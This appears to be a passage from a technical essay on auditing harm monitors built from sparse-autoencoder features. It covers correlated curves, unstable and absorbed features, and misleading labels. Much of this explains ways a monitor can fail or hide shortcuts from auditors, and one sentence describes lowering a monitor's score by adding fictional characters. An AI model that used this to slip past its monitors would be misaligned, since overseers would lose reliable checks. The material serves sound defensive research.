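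It is less clear that ordinary SAEs lose much by leaving out the products. PolySAE reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs, and often slightly less so. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports a similar result from a different design, which used combinations of SAE features to correct an ordinary SAE's errors. The correction removed 23 per cent of the error, but only 4.5 per cent of the correction came from products, and the rest came from its linear part. Interactions exist inside these models, but so far they explain a small share of SAE errors.

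### Layers that already contain the combination

Defenders of additive monitors can reply that the language model may combine the features itself. When an agent's report conflicts with a tool's result, the model might represent "the report is false" as a single direction at a later layer. The monitor would then need only one rising curve for that direction, even though its curves for the two original features were flat.

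If a model has separate directions for a and b, a linear probe can detect "a and b" by adding the two and setting a high threshold, or "a or b" by setting a low one. No threshold on a weighted sum can separate XOR, so a linear probe can detect it only if the model represents it along an additional direction. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models tend to do this even for pairs of features with no obvious reason to be combined. Samuel Marks, who later led the work on the occupation classifier, found this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that Shah was right.

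The obvious objection is that there are too many XORs for a model to compute each one separately. Just 20 features have about a million, counting those of larger groups as well as pairs. One answer in the post is that models represent XORs as a side effect of other computations. A commenter suggested that this happens because a model packs many computations into the same activations, so its representation of one feature changes slightly when another is present. A probe can detect that change.

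Accidental XORs would make additive monitors more capable, but they would also introduce new spurious cues. Suppose all the training prompts are in English. The features "harmful" and "either harmful or in French, but not both" then have the same value for every prompt, and a probe might give weight to both. On French prompts, the XOR feature is active for harmless requests and inactive for harmful ones, so a probe that relied on it heavily would rank those prompts backwards. Marks considers this a new reason to expect linear probes to generalise poorly, and one that extra training data can't easily fix, because there are so many possible combinations of features. Many probes do generalise, which suggests that the directions for basic features are usually stronger than those for XORs, though he points out that it isn't obvious why they should be.

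If later layers reliably contained the combinations of features that matter for harm, adding products of activations to a monitor should help less at those layers than at earlier ones. Oldfield and colleagues compared layers of the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, and their F1 scores don't fit that prediction.

| Layer | Linear probe | Polynomial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.47 | 84.42 | −0.05 |
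| 12 | 84.62 | 84.78 | +0.16 |
| 16 | 83.18 | 84.48 | +1.30 |
| 20 | 82.79 | 83.83 | +1.04 |

The products helped more at layers 16 and 20 than at the earlier ones, mainly because the linear probe got worse. Later layers increasingly prepare the model's next word, which may make a judgment about the whole prompt harder to read linearly. The larger Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear trend. A developer can't assume that monitoring a later layer will remove the need for pair terms, and has to compare layers for each model.

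Even if a layer contains the right combination, an additive monitor on SAE features can use it only if the SAE has learned a feature for it, and an auditor can approve that feature only if its name is accurate. A feature for "the report contradicts the tool's result" would be active on false claims of success and on false claims of failure. If nine of the ten texts used to name it were false claims of success, a language model might well call it "claims of success". An auditor who saw that name beside a steeply rising curve would probably delete the feature, even though it is one of the best in the monitor.

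## Correlated, unstable and mislabelled features

Even when features don't interact, the curves of an additive monitor can mislead an auditor. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, many pairs of curves fit the data equally well. Retraining the autoencoder can change the features, and their labels can be wrong. The evidence on curves comes from housing, court and medical data, so it applies to monitors by analogy. The evidence on autoencoders comes from language models, but few of the studies used the features in a monitor.

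### Three fits with the same predictions

Suppose a monitor has one feature for role-play and one for fictional characters, and both have almost the same value, x, in every training prompt. Together they add 2x to the log-odds of harm. The training data shows only this total, so the fitting program can divide it between the two features in any way. The table shows what three possible fits add to the score.

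| Role-play curve, characters curve | Both features at 2 | Only role-play at 2 | Only characters at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x, x | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3x, −x | 4 | 6 | −2 |

All three fits make the same predictions on the training prompts. In the last fit, fictional characters seem to make a prompt safer, much as asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients. The asthma patients did die less often, but the falling curve for fictional characters only cancels the excess in the role-play curve. An auditor who deleted the falling curve as implausible would raise the joint effect from 2x to 3x and cause more false alarms.

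Although the falling curve misrepresents the data, it accurately shows how the monitor scores inputs. If the monitor uses the third fit, an attacker can lower the score by adding fictional characters without role-play.

Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of a constant c and functions h₁ to hₙ, not all zero, such that

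c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ) = 0

for every example in the data. Adding any multiple of this sum to a fitted model changes its curves but not its predictions. In the example, h₁ is x₁ and h₂ is −x₂. Real data rarely satisfies the equation exactly, but an approximate version is enough to make the curves unreliable.

Checking correlations between features is not enough to rule this out. Siems and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed feature Z, with mean zero, and a second feature equal to |Z|. Their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve for Z produces exactly the same values as a straight line for |Z|.

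*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) demonstrates the problem with correlated features on artificial data. The outcome depends directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, and a fourth, X₃, almost determines X₅. A neural additive model given the three correct features had an average error of 0.528, and one given X₃ in place of X₅ had an error of 0.539. This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would see a clear curve for X₃, even though X₃ has no direct effect on the outcome. Centring the curves and purifying the pair terms remove other ambiguities in additive models, but not this one.

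### Different fitting methods, different conclusions

The choice of fitting method can affect what an auditor sees. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models to ten datasets using several methods. The average AUCs of the four best methods differed by at most 0.002. One dataset, COMPAS, contains records used to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. On this dataset, a model with smooth curves (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) with an AUC of 0.745 showed almost none.

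The variant always adds its next tree to the most useful feature, whereas an ordinary EBM takes the features in turn. The variant therefore makes little use of a feature if stronger ones already carry most of the same information. A flat curve for race doesn't show that the predictions are free of racial bias, because the bias may come through other features. Underusing a feature can also harm small groups. On census data used to predict income, the variant's error was 5 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race the census listed as "Other".

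Pruning a monitor to a few SAE features makes it readable, but it can remove the curve for the feature labelled as the shortcut and leave the shortcut's effect in a feature whose label looks more harmless. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models that use many features. A monitor built that way is more likely to include a curve for the suspicious feature, but the auditor has more curves to read, and each effect is split into smaller pieces across them.

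Fitting methods can also produce false details. When Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes in hospital data with outcomes generated from smooth curves, the tree-based models still showed a sudden jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225. With the real outcomes, the same jump had looked like the effect of a treatment threshold. But smooth models miss real jumps, so an auditor learns more from fitting both kinds than from fitting only one.

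### Reducing concurvity and checking for it

Siems and colleagues propose training the model to minimise

error + λ × average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)|

where the average covers all pairs of features. The penalty discourages curves that duplicate or cancel each other. They tested it on California house prices, training 60 neural additive models with the penalty and 60 without. Without it, the curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled out. With it, both were nearly flat, and the importance of each feature varied less between runs. The curve for median income, which overlaps little with other features, hardly changed. The average test error rose by about 10 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.64.

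The penalty makes a model easier to read, but it can't identify which of two identical features matters. It tends to keep one at random and flatten the other. Zhang and colleagues also found that curves could become less correlated under the penalty but still depend on each other nonlinearly, so the separate effect of each feature remained unclear.

The simplest check, which Agarwal and colleagues use, is to overlay the curves from several training runs, ideally with resampled data as well as new random seeds. A curve that changes direction between runs is not a sound basis for an edit. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a curve is reliable, because an EBM tends to divide an effect between two correlated features in the same way each time, so the auditor should also try another fitting method. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally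 well, so that the experts can use their knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

The auditor can also group overlapping features and plot the sum of their curves. In the example, the sum is 2x for all three fits, so the false protective effect disappears. But the sum applies only while the features vary together. To test what happens when only one is present, the auditor has to write prompts with role-play but no named characters, and others with named characters but no role-play, and score them with the monitor. The scores show which fit the monitor uses. Deciding which fit is right also requires labels for the new prompts.

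### Autoencoders that learn different features

Retraining an SAE changes its features, whereas refitting a pneumonia model leaves features such as age the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one with a single feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the overall similarity of their directions. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

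The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The nearest feature in the other autoencoder responded to letters inside longer words. Two teams following the same procedure could therefore get partly different lists of features, and a cue with its own feature in one list might have none in the other.

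The information is more stable than the features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a study in which individual features often did not recur, but the spaces they spanned mostly did. A second autoencoder may therefore divide the same information differently, much as the fits in the example divided the same effect in different ways.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run, but in one type of autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features had a strict match in the large run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

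An auditor can train a second autoencoder with a new seed, refit the monitor on its features and repeat the audit. A suspicious feature that appears in both audits is unlikely to be an accident of training, but one that appears only once may still be real, because many meaningful features have no match in the other autoencoder. Comparing the two monitors' behaviour is more informative. If adding role-play to a set of prompts raises both monitors' scores by similar amounts, both rely on the cue, whatever features they use to represent it.

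### Massive activations

Auditors usually begin with the most important features, but Delisle and Tan found that in several models these features rarely recurred in a second run. They ranked features by how much switching each one off damaged the model's predictions of text. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across GPT-2 and four other models, the average for the top 50 ranged from 43.5 to 48.

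The cause is that a few activations in language models take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first in a text. These values help direct the model's attention, and they are so large that most of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, up to 99.9 per cent of it in the middle layers. An autoencoder must reconstruct this direction accurately to avoid a huge error, but it can do so in many ways.

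For example, suppose the activations are (100, 0). The autoencoder can use one feature with the direction (1, 0) and the value 100, or two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with the value 83.3. The second coordinates of these two features cancel, so the result is again (100, 0). TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their values are, so it allows both solutions, and the random starting weights determine which one the autoencoder learns.

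Switching off one of the two features leaves (50, −67). The second coordinate should be zero, and this error disrupts the rest of the model's computation. The feature therefore looks very important, although it represents no concept and exists only because of how this autoencoder happened to divide the direction. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced at least 88 per cent of the damage, so most of the damage came from those parts no longer cancelling out.

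Their correction, which they call a bypass, has three steps:

1. Find the direction along which the activations vary most.
2. Remove it from the activations and train the autoencoder on what remains.
3. Add the removed part back to the autoencoder's output before passing it to the language model.

In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing autoencoder, the auditor can instead exclude features from the ranking if their squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removed fewer than 4 per cent of the features and worked about as well.

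The problem depends on the model and the type of autoencoder. The two Gemma models were largely free of it, and so were older autoencoders that penalise large feature values. In the example, such a penalty favours the single feature, which has a total value of 100, over the pair, which has 167. Most of the general instability remains after the correction, with only 44 to 68 per cent of all features having a match.

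Delisle and Tan point out that researchers use rankings of this kind to find spurious features in classifiers, as Marks and colleagues did with the occupation probe. But Marks and colleagues ranked features by their effect on the probe's error, not on the model's predictions of text. A monitor's most important features might be less affected, but nobody appears to have checked.

The dominant direction can also hide how much information an autoencoder loses. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variation in the activations but left 33 per cent of the variation outside that direction unexplained. A developer who saw only the first figure would conclude that the monitor loses almost no information by using readable features.

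### Splitting and absorption

When a larger autoencoder splits a general feature such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", each piece can still have a clear meaning. Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead and carried the first-letter information.

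Training for sparsity produces these exceptions. Without absorption, the autoencoder needs two active features for "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. If it adds the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" feature, it needs only one and reconstructs the activations equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the autoencoder's feature for the general one stayed inactive wherever the specific one was present.

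They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser autoencoders. Ghosh and colleagues report that more training data does not reliably reduce it.

Absorption can make a curve look clean while another feature carries the exceptions. In the earlier hypothetical monitor for cyberattacks, setting the role-play curve to zero lowered the harmless pirate story's probability from 60 to 10 per cent. Now suppose the autoencoder also has a pirate feature that has absorbed role-play. On the pirate story, the role-play feature is silent and contributes −0.3, while the pirate feature contributes 2.9. The score is

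−2.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 2.9 = 0.4

which is the same as before. But when the auditor sets the role-play curve to zero, the score rises to 0.7 and the probability to 67 per cent. The auditor has deleted the shortcut by name, and the monitor still applies it to pirates.

A legitimate feature can have gaps of the same kind. A feature for "requests for a dangerous poison" might have a steadily rising curve but not activate on requests for ricin, because a ricin feature has absorbed the concept. If ricin is rare in the training data, pruning may remove the ricin feature, and the monitor will then miss those requests.

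An auditor can look for gaps by collecting texts that contain the concept and listing those on which the feature does not activate. Chanin and colleagues did this by training a linear probe for each letter, finding words that the probe classified correctly but on which the feature did not activate, and testing which other feature carried the information. The method needs labelled examples, so it works only for concepts the auditor has thought of. Their measure also counts only cases in which one other feature clearly carries the information instead, so it probably underestimates absorption.

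### Names that miss part of the pattern

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to check descriptions that three language models had each written for 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers compared the descriptions with 20 texts per feature, chosen to cover weak as well as strong activations, and judged the descriptions adequate for 45 to 51 per cent of the features. They attributed most of the inadequate descriptions to the autoencoder, because the texts had no common pattern to describe. The rest left out a pattern in the wording or a shared context.

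These percentages are rough. Each researcher gave final labels to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of label with a reference set that one of them had prepared with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's labels only 0.23 to 0.29, although the reference set contained many unusually difficult features.

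The finding about automatic scores matters more for an audit. In the reference set, a rule based only on these scores identified 10 per cent of the features without a coherent pattern and accepted 58 per cent of them as well explained. A passing score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one meaning, and an auditor might give a plausible reason for the shape of a feature's curve even when the feature has no coherent meaning.

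A description can also be accurate and still mislead. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked sound on its own, and one of the researchers noticed the exception only by reading the two features side by side.

Comparing several independent descriptions helps, but language models may share blind spots. Reading the descriptions first can also bias the reader. One of the three researchers read them first, and reversed three judgments after looking more closely at the texts.

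We also can't infer what a feature does inside the AI from its name, even if the name is correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the model's output.

### Features that match a concept but never activate

A researcher can look for a concept's SAE feature without relying on a description, by finding the direction in activation space that represents the concept and then the feature closest to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this method on a small artificial model whose true concepts were known. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 concepts had a close match, but two of the matched features were never active when their concept was present, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

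The model had stored two concepts as opposite ends of one direction. The autoencoder learned a single feature for that direction, and ReLU lets the feature respond to only one end. The matching assigned this feature to both concepts because it ignored the sign of the similarity.

In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active for their concept. Bal's summary describes all 17 as meeting the usual standard for a match, a similarity of 0.90, but the detailed results identify only one that did. In a later run, 18 matches met the standard, and three of those were inactive. The evidence from a real language model is thin. Only seven of 83 concepts had an acceptable match in GPT-2, by a looser standard, and one of those seven features was never active.

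An auditor can easily check a feature's label by running texts that contain the labelled concept through the model and counting how often the feature is active. If the feature is never active, its curve can't be used to tell how the monitor treats that concept. Even a feature that is active on these texts may respond to many other things, so the auditor also needs to run texts without the concept.

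Pairs of edited texts are better still, because they test the feature's name and the monitor together. The auditor adds the concept to a text or removes it, then records how the feature and the monitor's score change. If the score changes and the feature doesn't, the monitor is using the concept through some other feature. Editing can also change a text's length or tone, so the auditor should compare the result with edits of similar size that leave the concept unchanged.
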